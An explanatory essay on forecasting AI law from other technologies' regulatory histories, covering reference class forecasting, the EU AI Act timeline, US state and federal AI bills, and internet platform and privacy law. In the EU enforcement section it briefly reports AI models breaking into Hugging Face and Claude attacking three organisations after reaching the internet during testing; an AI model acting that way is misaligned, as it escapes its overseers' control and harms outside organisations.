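# Forecasting AI law from the regulatory histories of other technologies

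## What a reference class is, and what it can say about future law

Forecasting AI law means estimating which legal rules governments will adopt for artificial intelligence, when they will adopt them, and what form the rules will take. Because AI law has only a few years of history, forecasters often look at how governments came to regulate older technologies, such as aircraft, nuclear power, genetic engineering or the internet, and expect something similar for AI. A single past case used this way is an *analogue*. A *reference class* is a set of past cases that a forecaster picks because they resemble the new one, and whose outcomes the forecaster uses to predict how the new one will turn out. The share of those cases in which some outcome occurred is that outcome's *base rate*.

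Forecasters take the *outside view* when they start from base rates and the *inside view* when they reason from the particulars of the case. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock illustrates the difference, in a passage from *Superforecasting* that Econlib quotes, with the question of whether a family called the Renzettis owns a pet. Good forecasters begin with the share of American households that own a pet, about 62%, and only then adjust it for what they know about the Renzettis. For a bill on AI, the inside view takes in the sponsors, the committee votes and the lobbying, while the outside view takes in how often, and how soon, legislatures passed such laws for earlier technologies.

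### How the method works

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, set out the method now known as reference class forecasting. They had noticed that people planning a project think about its parts and ignore how similar projects went. Any one mishap, such as a strike or a late delivery, is unlikely. But ten independent mishaps with a 5% chance each leave a 40% chance of at least one, and planners underestimate this combined risk. Kahneman and Tversky proposed asking how long similar projects usually take.

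Their own example is a publisher who wants to know how many copies a book will sell. In plain steps, the publisher would:

1. Choose past cases: earlier books that are similar enough for the comparison to mean something and numerous enough to count.
2. Read off the distribution of outcomes. Here the average is 4,000 copies, and the spread around it matters too.
3. Place the new case in that distribution. The manuscript is impressive, and the publisher's own guess is 12,000.
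4. Adjust, by pulling the guess back towards the class average. How far depends on how good such guesses tend to be.

For the last step, Kahneman and Tversky give a formula. Suppose the publisher, shown two manuscripts, could pick the better seller 80% of the time. They turn that into a rough measure of predictability, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and keep only that fraction of the gap between the guess and the average, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. A publisher whose picks were no better than a coin toss would have a predictability of 0 and should forecast 4,000 for every book. The range of plausible outcomes should also depend on predictability. If the correlation between predictions and results is 0.4, the range for one book is only about 8% narrower than the range for the whole class (√(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.92), so knowing the particular case adds less precision than most people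 expect.

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg brought the method into practice. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) reports that roads cost on average 20.4% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and railways 44.7% more, and that forecasts did not improve over the 70 years of data. The method corrects for this by adding the typical overrun for a project's class to its budget. British transport officials and the Treasury decided in 2004 to do this for large projects. The method also allows for adjustment. The final step in the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) is to consider whether the project is more or less risky than the rest of its class.

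Flyvbjerg also retells a story of Kahneman's. Members of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel each estimated that the job would take between 18 and 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. He had known this when he wrote down his own estimate. The team finished eight years later.

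### One case, many classes

The first step hides a difficulty that philosophers call the reference class problem. An event can be classified in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers usually treat this as a fault in the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the rival interpretations of probability have versions of it as well. An underground railway, for example, is both a rail project and a tunnel. On a budget of $1 billion, the predicted overrun from Flyvbjerg's figures is $447 million if it is classed as rail and $338 million if it is classed as a tunnel. Kahneman and Tversky described the trade-off between a broad class, which supplies more cases, and a narrow one, whose cases are more alike, but they offered no rule for choosing.

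The choice of reference class matters somewhat for an underground railway, but for political events it can decide the answer. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor place forecasting problems on a spectrum according to how closely the process behind the new event resembles the process behind past ones. Coin tosses are at one end. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of past data, which insurers can tolerate. Geopolitics is much further along. They quote Tetlock's example of Greece possibly leaving the euro in 2015, which could be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. Tetlock thinks such classes still help. Narayanan and Kapoor agree for geopolitics but not for human extinction caused by AI, because they find no past events similar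 enough to use as a reference class.

AI law is somewhat similar to the Greek case. Passing a law is an ordinary political event, but AI can be described in many ways. *AI is Like…* (Maas 2023) collects 55 analogies for AI, among them software, a weapon, a tool, and the new electricity. Many of the things AI is compared to have their own regulatory records, and those records differ.

This leads to the complaint that opponents will each put forward a different reference class. The best-known version is from a long argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over how suddenly advanced AI would transform the world. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called this "reference class tennis" and listed three classes for the same event. One blogger had put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had an alleged success rate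 of zero. Hanson had put it among the few past jumps in the rate of growth, such as farming and industry. Yudkowsky would have put it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that the event had obviously belonged to their class. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view*, such a dispute can end only when someone quits, saying "I'm taking my reference class and going home!"

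Yudkowsky objects that the evidence for the outside view comes from cases that are much alike. For example, students who expected to finish their essays ten days early finished one day early, as they usually had before. The outside view's success in predicting such cases does not carry over to a class that someone has assembled from four episodes in the history of the planet.

Hanson (2005) had already argued in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that useful comparisons do not need near-identical cases. Even an event that people predict will be unlike anything before belongs to the class of events described that way, and one could count how many of those happened. Yudkowsky replied that one cannot make up a class that is not immediately obvious and then call it an outside view. In the comments under the 2010 post, Hanson added that people can still compare rival abstractions by their reliability,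 ambiguity and track records.

That last suggestion is the most useful one for law, because legislatures have already dealt with several new technologies and a forecaster can check whether a given class would have predicted what they did. No one can check a class of growth jumps this way, because there are no earlier arrivals of superhuman AI to compare it with. The check reduces reference class tennis but doesn't end it, since two classes may fit the past equally well and still disagree about AI. *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), written by a superforecaster, advises consulting several classes. A commenter replied that the hard part is deciding how much weight to give each one, and the superforecaster agreed that simple averaging is not as good as working out what can be learned from each model.

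People also often invoke the outside view without using a reference class. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, guessed that only a fifth of uses involved one, and described analogy as a reference class held to lower standards, with a smaller sample and looser similarity. By that measure, a prediction that AI law will develop as internet law did is an analogy, since it has a sample of one.

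### Why law is harder than building costs

Flyvbjerg's method requires credible data on enough projects to support a statistical conclusion. Even in construction, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes finding good projects with valid data as the hardest and slowest part of the work. Still, Flyvbjerg could draw on several hundred transport forecasts, while people who write about AI law return to perhaps half a dozen technologies. If three technologies in a class of five got a dedicated national statute within ten years, the base rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to about 95%, a range that a forecaster could have guessed without studying any history.

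The outcome is also harder to define than a cost overrun, which is a percentage. "The government regulated it" might refer to a court ruling, an agency guideline, a state statute, a federal statute or a treaty, and for one technology these can be decades apart. Even a single instrument can be hard to classify. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told agencies to write rules and required developers to share safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A forecaster has to decide whether that counts as regulation before looking at any other technology, or they will tend to choose whichever answer suits the forecast.

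When cases look too different to compare, Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing a different quantity. For example, percentage cost overruns can be compared across development projects in unrelated technologies, even though the costs themselves can't. Similarly, instead of asking when AI will be regulated, a forecaster could ask what share of bills that clear one chamber become law, or how many years usually pass between a first bill and a first statute. These questions have many more past cases to draw on, but they are narrower, and a forecaster who answers them well may still know little about what the eventual law will contain.

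The third and least visible difficulty is that the best-known histories are mostly of technologies that ended up regulated. Suppose that twenty technologies caused public concern over some period, that eight got a dedicated law within ten years, and that scholars wrote books about those eight. A forecaster who builds a reference class from the books will find that every technology in it got a law, although the true rate was 40%. Kahneman's curriculum expert avoided this error only because he remembered the teams that gave up, and nobody keeps a comparable record of laws that were never passed. General claims about technology are prone to the same error. RWTH Aachen's project page *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* says that any major technology innovation since 1865 has spurred calls for new international laws. That may be true, but a technology that prompted no such calls would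 have been less likely to be counted as major.

Some cases are also unfinished. If a technology appeared eight years ago and still has no dedicated law, its regulatory lag is at least eight years. Statisticians call such a case censored. A forecaster who drops censored cases because they have no end date will underestimate the typical lag.

Flyvbjerg's argument for the outside view in construction is also weaker when applied to law. Construction planners are known to be optimistic, and they sometimes lie to win funding. Base rates correct for both. We don't yet know whether people who forecast legislation are consistently biased in one direction, so the gain from using base rates in law is less certain. Kahneman and Tversky claimed a more modest benefit that still applies, which is some protection against completely unrealistic predictions. They also warned that an estimate close to the class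 average will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything previously seen.

### Timing, shape and the starting date

A forecast can concern a rule's *timing*, meaning when it arrives, or its *shape*, meaning what it covers, who makes it, which legal instrument they use and whether it lasts. Each technology in a reference class supplies one number for timing, so the class yields an average and a spread. For shape, each supplies categories, such as statute or agency rule and one national law or many state ones, so the class yields the share in each category. A forecaster could predict the correct year for a federal AI statute but expect it to create a licensing agency when Congress instead writes a disclosure duty. An earlier technology may be a good guide to shape but not to timing if the same committees and agencies are in charge but AI is spreading ten times faster.

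The choice of starting date can also distort a forecast of timing. In a hypothetical example, engineers demonstrate a device in 1990, a company sells the first one in 2002, a quarter of households own one by 2012, and the legislature passes the first dedicated statute in 2015. The table gives the regulatory lag from each of the three possible starting dates and the forecast for AI that follows from it.

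| Clock starts at | Lag for the device | Same event for AI | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 25 years | mid-1950s, when researchers coined the term | about 1980 |
| First product | 13 years | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | late 2035 |
| Mass use | 3 years | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | late 2025 |

Most people would discard the first row as absurd. The other two are harder to choose between, because a single release was a new kind of product and reached a mass public within weeks. The forecasts differ by ten years, even though every date in the device's history is beyond dispute. A published lag therefore means little unless its author states which events begin and end it, and uses the same two events for every technology in the class.

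### Advising and predicting

Most writing that compares AI with earlier technologies does not try to predict anything. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), an essay from George Washington University, draws preliminary lessons about how AI *should* be regulated from the histories of commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) examines the same three technologies and favours flexible rules and close work with industry. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, matches types of AI to models of governance, with something like the nuclear regime for AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor, and something like the internet's for AI with minimal risks.

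The largest survey of one such comparison is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations, so her sample can't be used to estimate how rare predictive work is. She defends the analogy against critics who object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different. She argues that differences can be instructive, since learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson, and that old proposals widen the range of ideas policymakers will consider. These are fair reasons for an adviser to use the analogy, but they don't help a forecaster, so advice and prediction need separate standards. For example, someone designing an international body for AI can use the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under a similar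 body, as a precedent, while someone estimating whether governments will create such a body would count the plan as a case in which they declined.

Advisory work can also mislead a forecaster because advisers choose cases for the lessons they teach. Those cases tend to be striking successes or failures, so they are a poor sample. Nor has anyone shown that the lessons improve the advice. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, by Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, describes a workshop that used history to plan AI policy, and recommends designing future workshops to measure whether the history helped.

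Even so, a forecaster should read the advice, because lawmakers read it too. RAND observes that people already justify models of governance by comparing AI to other things, and Maas describes how a comparison can steer policy, as when officials who think of AI as a product turn to product safety law. The effect has limits. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order policies. People who read about it as a "virus" leaned more towards public health measures, but most of them still chose law and order. The comparison scholars discuss most may also differ from the one drafters use. Nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk from AI, according to Hatz, while the European Union based the risk approach in its AI Act on product safety law.

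## AI law from 2021 to December 2026

A forecaster can check any of these histories against what governments have already done about AI. That record begins in April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the first broad AI statute. By 6 December 2026, the EU had enacted that statute, and legislators had postponed parts of it before it fully applied. A few US states had also passed AI laws, while Congress had received many proposals but had passed no general AI statute.

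### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. The Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels. The highest covers banned practices, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring exams or deciding on loans, and carries the heaviest duties. The third covers some other systems, such as chatbots, which only have to disclose that they are AI. Most AI falls in the lowest level and has no duties under the Act.

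A general-purpose model fits badly into this scheme because it has no particular use, and lawmakers added provisions for such models only later. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, adding a new title on AI systems that can serve many purposes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. ChatGPT had been public for only six days, so the title can't have been a response to it. Parliament's version of 14 June 2023, however, was a significant update in reaction to generative AI, according to Cicero's *AI Act*, a Czech legal research note.

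The EU's AI Act nearly failed over its new rules for foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. On 10 November 2023 Germany, France and Italy opposed Parliament's strict approach to these models. According to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*, the Council wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead. Parliament and the Council settled on tiers, with stricter rules for "high-impact" models, and reached a deal on the Act on 9 December. A close reader of the April 2021 proposal could have predicted the bans and the high-risk duties quite well, but would have missed the chapter on foundation models, which now matters most to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

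| Step | Date | Months since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | – |
| Council adopts its position | 6 December 2022 | 19.5 |
| Parliament adopts its position | 14 June 2023 | 6 |
| Political agreement | 9 December 2023 | 6 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 8 |
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 6 |
| Duties on general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 6 |
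| Commission proposes to amend the Act | 19 November 2025 | 3.5 |
| Amendment enters into force | 27 July 2026 | 8 |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2026 | under 1 |
| Duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (before the amendment, 2 August 2026) | 16 |
| Duties apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 (before the amendment, 2 August 2027) | 8 |

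The Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, and the last date in the table falls more than seven years after the proposal. A forecast that "the EU will regulate AI by 2024" was therefore right if it meant entry into force, but about four years early if it meant the last date in the table.

#### Powers over general-purpose models

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. It says that its AI Office used the time for technical talks with developers, and that it still prefers to start with such talks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce risks,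 and fine it up to 3% of global annual turnover.

The strongest power is in Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer who ignores a request. This power is weaker than licensing, because a developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

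The first test of the EU AI Act's enforcement may come soon. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and could open formal investigations in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing their replies. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree over whether that exemption covers incidents during internal tests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models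 by 2030.

#### The 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties were due to begin on the same day as these powers, but the technical standards were late. Companies that follow an official EU "harmonised standard" are presumed to comply with the law, so the standards are the practical guide to what it requires. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date, traces the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished. In the amendment's preamble, the Council of the European Union (2026) and Parliament also blamed countries that had been slow to set up their national authorities.

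The Commission had proposed to tie the new start dates to the readiness of standards, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. They then had to adopt the change before the old start date of 2 August, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported as their aim after they struck a deal in May. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its approval on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates publication to 24 July and entry into force to 27 July, six days before the old start date.

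Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. This fairly describes the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, but the amendment also took machinery out of the Act's direct reach and left the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. It also added a ninth ban, which took effect in December 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release carried by the EU's diplomatic service, presents the ban as one of the law's main achievements. Because the amendment loosened some rules and tightened others, a forecast of only whether the EU would loosen or tighten its AI law in 2026 would have been hard to score.

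### The US states

The first state laws on AI were narrow. Illinois passed a law on AI analysis of video job interviews in 2019, and in March 2024 Utah passed one requiring some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. Colorado passed the first broad law in May 2024. Like the EU's high-risk rules, it covered AI that influences important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

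Colorado's original AI law, signed in May 2024, never took effect. It was due to start on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature moved the date to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the law with a narrower one, based mainly on notice and disclosure, that begins on 1 January 2027. A forecaster who counted Colorado as regulated in May 2024 was right that the law had been signed, but as of December 2026 no company has had to comply with either version.

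California's SB 1047 was an early attempt at a *frontier AI law*, a law that places duties on developers of the most capable general models. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

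Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly one year after the veto he signed SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It has applied since 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. SB 53 is mostly about disclosure, and it dropped the vetoed bill's outside audits, shutdown requirement and duty to hold back a dangerous model.

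New York's law changed in a similar way, although its governor signed it. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, which banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments that removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and gave oversight to a new office in its financial regulator. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

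The Illinois legislature passed its own frontier bill, SB 315, in May 2026. The state constitution requires a bill to reach the governor within 30 days of passing, and it becomes law 60 days later unless the governor vetoes it. The passage date is safe to use, but scoring the bill as enacted requires checking what the governor did.

### The federal government

The federal government has acted mainly through the president. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 lasted under 15 months. In an executive order of December 2025, Donald Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws that his administration considered too burdensome, and asked for a legislative proposal to send to Congress. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, so the laws in California and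 New York remained law.

To displace state AI laws, the administration needs *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Supporters argue that without it companies face a *state patchwork* of different duties in every state. Opponents reply that preemption without strong federal rules would remove the state laws without replacing them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In late 2025 Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill but left it out.

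The White House published its own framework in March 2026. It asked Congress to override state laws on AI development, leave states free to protect children and police fraud, and not create a new AI regulator. On 4 June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan text. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law.

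The June draft would probably have suspended much of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because they are laws about developing models. Colorado's law is mostly about using AI to make decisions, and it might well have survived. A question such as "Will Congress preempt state AI laws?" could therefore resolve either way on the same statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group called the draft too weak on the dangers of advanced AI.

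Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that there were dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September. A Senate draft followed that month, and House members put forward rival plans in November, the month of the midterm elections. None had become law by 6 December. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but the bills must start over in a House and Senate with new members.

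Congress has not passed a general AI statute in the more than 48 months since ChatGPT's release, so in a forecast of timing that statute is a censored case. It has passed narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours. Counting that act as the first federal AI law gives a lag of 30 months.

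### China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

China moved fastest, by issuing agency rules on particular uses of AI instead of passing one statute. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. For generative AI, regulators published draft measures in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. Public chatbot services that could sway opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and in practice companies do this before launch. China still has no general AI law. South Korea's parliament passed one in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026, although the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Japan passed a law in May 2025 that promotes AI and asks companies to cooperate with the government, with no penalties if they refuse. The UK government has discussed legislation on the most powerful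 models since July 2024 but still relies on existing regulators and voluntary testing agreements with developers. A forecaster who looked only at the EU and the United States would overestimate how long a first rule takes and might assume that national AI laws always carry penalties.

### Outcomes to predict

Seven outcomes from this record can be put to each older technology.

| Outcome | What counts | Record on 6 December 2026 |
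|---|---|---|
| First binding law | A national or EU-wide rule with legal force, written for AI | China, March 2022, for recommendation algorithms. The EU's Act of August 2024 was the first comprehensive statute. |
| First US state law | A state statute that puts duties on private developers or users of AI across many industries | Colorado, signed May 2024, still not in force. The first frontier law was California's, signed September 2025 and in force since January 2026. |
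| First general federal statute | An act of Congress that puts duties on private AI developers in general | None |
| Preemption | An act of Congress that overrides or suspends state AI laws | None. The Senate rejected a ten-year version in July 2025. |
| Postponement | A legislature delays duties that it has already enacted | The EU, by 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems and 12 for AI in products. Colorado, twice. |
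| Incident reporting | A legal duty on developers to report serious incidents to a public authority | The EU since August 2025 and California since January 2026. New York follows in January 2027. |
| Power to block a release | An authority can stop a general model from reaching the public, or have it withdrawn | The EU can have a model withdrawn, since August 2026. China assesses many public services before launch. The laws in California and New York give no such power. |

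## Internet platforms

Vermeer's account of the internet as an analogue for AI is mostly about the network itself. The US government funded the early research, handed the backbone to private companies in 1995, and left engineers to settle the standards. Someone forecasting AI law needs to know instead how legislatures treated the companies that built services on that network, which varied by subject. Congress protected platforms from lawsuits over their users' posts, never passed a general privacy law, overrode the states on spam and internet taxes, and passed a few laws to protect children. The EU passed general statutes on both privacy and platforms. A forecaster in late 2022 could have reached different views of AI law depending on which of these they used as the precedent.

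### Liability

In 1991 a federal court in New York held that CompuServe, an online service that did not review what appeared on its forums, was not liable for a libel it knew nothing about. The court compared the service to a bookshop. In May 1995 a New York state court reached the opposite result for a rival service, Prodigy, because Prodigy moderated its message boards and so acted like a publisher. Under these two rulings a company could lower its legal risk by not moderating.

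Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote a provision, known as Section 230, to change that. President Clinton signed it on 8 February 1996 as part of a larger telecommunications law. Its main rule, as summarized by Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, is that online services are not the publishers or speakers of what other people post. Section 230 also protects services that remove material in good faith. It does not protect services from federal criminal law or copyright claims, but it overrides conflicting state laws.

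The rule came less than a year after the government handed over the backbone. If we count from the other obvious starting point, when engineers published the internet's basic protocols, it took 22 years.

Section 230 has lasted 30 years, although both Donald Trump and Joe Biden called for its repeal in 2020. That December, Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it contained no repeal, and Congress overrode the veto. Congress has narrowed the protection substantially only once, in April 2018, when it removed it for some claims about sex trafficking. The latest attempt at repeal, the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), has ten sponsors, five from each party, and would end Section 230 two years after enactment. In a statement from the Senate Judiciary Committee, Senator Dick Durbin argued that the deadline would force technology companies to negotiate. The bill had not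 reached the Senate floor by spring 2026, according to Medill. A House version would end the protection on 31 December 2026, but the Free Speech Coalition's tracking page, *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act*, lists no action since the bill's introduction.

An early rule can last like this for reasons that have little to do with its quality. In 1996, the burden of getting a bill through Congress shifted from supporters of legal protection for platforms to its critics, who needed both chambers and usually the president. Meanwhile, companies built businesses that depended on the protection and grew rich enough to defend it. Vermeer describes the general problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, that a new technology is easy to change while its effects are unclear but hard to change once they are clear.

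Section 230 also shaped the later debate over platform liability, in which most proposals were to keep, amend or repeal it. Its critics disagreed about what should change. CSIS's 2023 essay *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* points out that Democrats wanted changes that would lead platforms to moderate more, while Republicans who suspected platforms of liberal bias wanted the opposite. A bill that only sets an end date avoids this dispute because its sponsors do not have to agree on a replacement. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230, so one of the first things Congress discussed about chatbots was whether the 1996 law covered them.

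Courts have moved faster than Congress, and a forecaster who watched only Section 230 would have missed a large change in what platforms can be sued for. In March 2026 juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to young users, and the New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. Senator Durbin used the verdicts to renew his call to repeal Section 230, according to MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026).

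The history of internet platforms suggested that Congress would give AI developers an early shield from lawsuits, perhaps within a year or two of ChatGPT, and then find it hard to remove. Congress has not passed such a shield, though Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill in June 2025 that would give developers conditional immunity. Early AI laws have also been easier to change so far than that history suggested. Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, and the EU amended its own before it fully applied. This is probably because Section 230 gave companies a protection they wanted to keep, whereas the Colorado and EU laws imposed costs they had reason to lobby against. If so, early protections for AI companies are likely to last longer than early duties.

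### Privacy

In September 2002, California enacted the first law requiring companies to tell people when someone steals their data. It took effect in July 2003. No other state followed for about two and a half years. In February 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint revealed that fraudsters had obtained personal records from it. At first it notified only about 35,000 Californians, because no other state required it to notify people. After officials in other states demanded the same for their residents, ChoicePoint notified more than 100,000 other people. Roughly twenty states passed notification laws that year. Alabama and South Dakota were the last, in March 2018, fifteen and a half years after California. Congress debated general notification bills throughout this period but passed none, although a 2009 federal law covers health records.

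Breach notification is the closest thing in internet law to the AI incident reporting duties that California and New York have since adopted. Breach laws began by requiring companies to warn the people affected, while the AI laws require a report to the state, which may disclose little of it publicly. An AI incident is therefore less likely to become a scandal through letters to customers, as ChoicePoint's breach did.

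General privacy law came later. In 2018 a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, gathered enough signatures to put a strict privacy measure on California's ballot. In June, legislators passed a bill within a week so that he would withdraw the measure. *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report 2025* (Fazlioglu, 2025) counts 19 states with comprehensive laws by mid-2025, and *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (Venable, 2026) adds four more.

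| Year of passage | New states | Total | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 1 | California |
| 2019–2020 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 2021 | 2 | 3 | Virginia, Colorado |
| 2022 | 2 | 5 | Utah, Connecticut |
| 2023 | 7 | 12 | Delaware, Indiana, Iowa, Montana, Oregon, Tennessee, Texas |
| 2024 | 7 | 19 | Kentucky, Maryland, Minnesota, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Rhode Island |
| 2025 | 0 | 19 | – |
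| 2026, to July | 4 | 23 | Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Vermont |

The legal blog Byte Back (2026) counts 24 states because it includes Florida. Florida's 2023 law applies only to companies that have more than $1 billion in annual revenue and meet other tests, such as running a large app store. Whether the law is "comprehensive" depends on the definition, so a forecasting question about the number of states would have to specify in advance whether Florida counts.

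According to Byte Back, most of these laws let consumers see, correct and delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising, usually leave enforcement to the state attorney general, and mostly don't let consumers sue. California acted first and prompted other states to pass laws, but their template came from Virginia, whose law is easier on business than California's.

Two serious federal privacy bills failed. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the House never voted on it, after Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California objected that it would weaken her state's protections. In June 2024 the same committee cancelled its vote on a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act. The newest version, a Republican proposal called the SECURE Data Act, has not become law. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash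 over AI and data* (2026) reports that supporters at a June hearing wanted one national standard instead of a growing patchwork of state laws, while critics feared it would weaken the stronger ones. Consent also appears to have been disputed, judging by the title of Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

Of the internet histories, privacy law would have given the most accurate general picture of American AI law. A forecaster using it in late 2022 would have expected states to legislate first and copy each other, and Congress to get stuck on whether to override them. All of this has happened. Some of the people are also the same. For example, Colorado state senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the state's 2021 privacy law and its 2024 AI law.

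Privacy law was a worse guide to how quickly AI laws would spread between states. After California's breach law, and again after its 2018 privacy law, more than two years passed before another state followed. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law less than three months after California's. Byte Back also suggests that the similarity of state privacy laws could give Congress a basis for a federal one. State frontier AI laws are converging too, but state privacy laws have been converging for five years and Congress has not yet passed a federal one.

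### Spam and internet taxes

In two cases Congress did override the states. The first was spam. *Junk E-Mail* (Smith, 2004), a report for members of Congress, cites a filtering company's estimate that spam rose from 8% of all email in January 2001 to 56% in November 2003. Thirty-eight states had passed laws against it. According to *CAN SPAM Act* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2004), Congress had considered dozens of proposals and adopted none.

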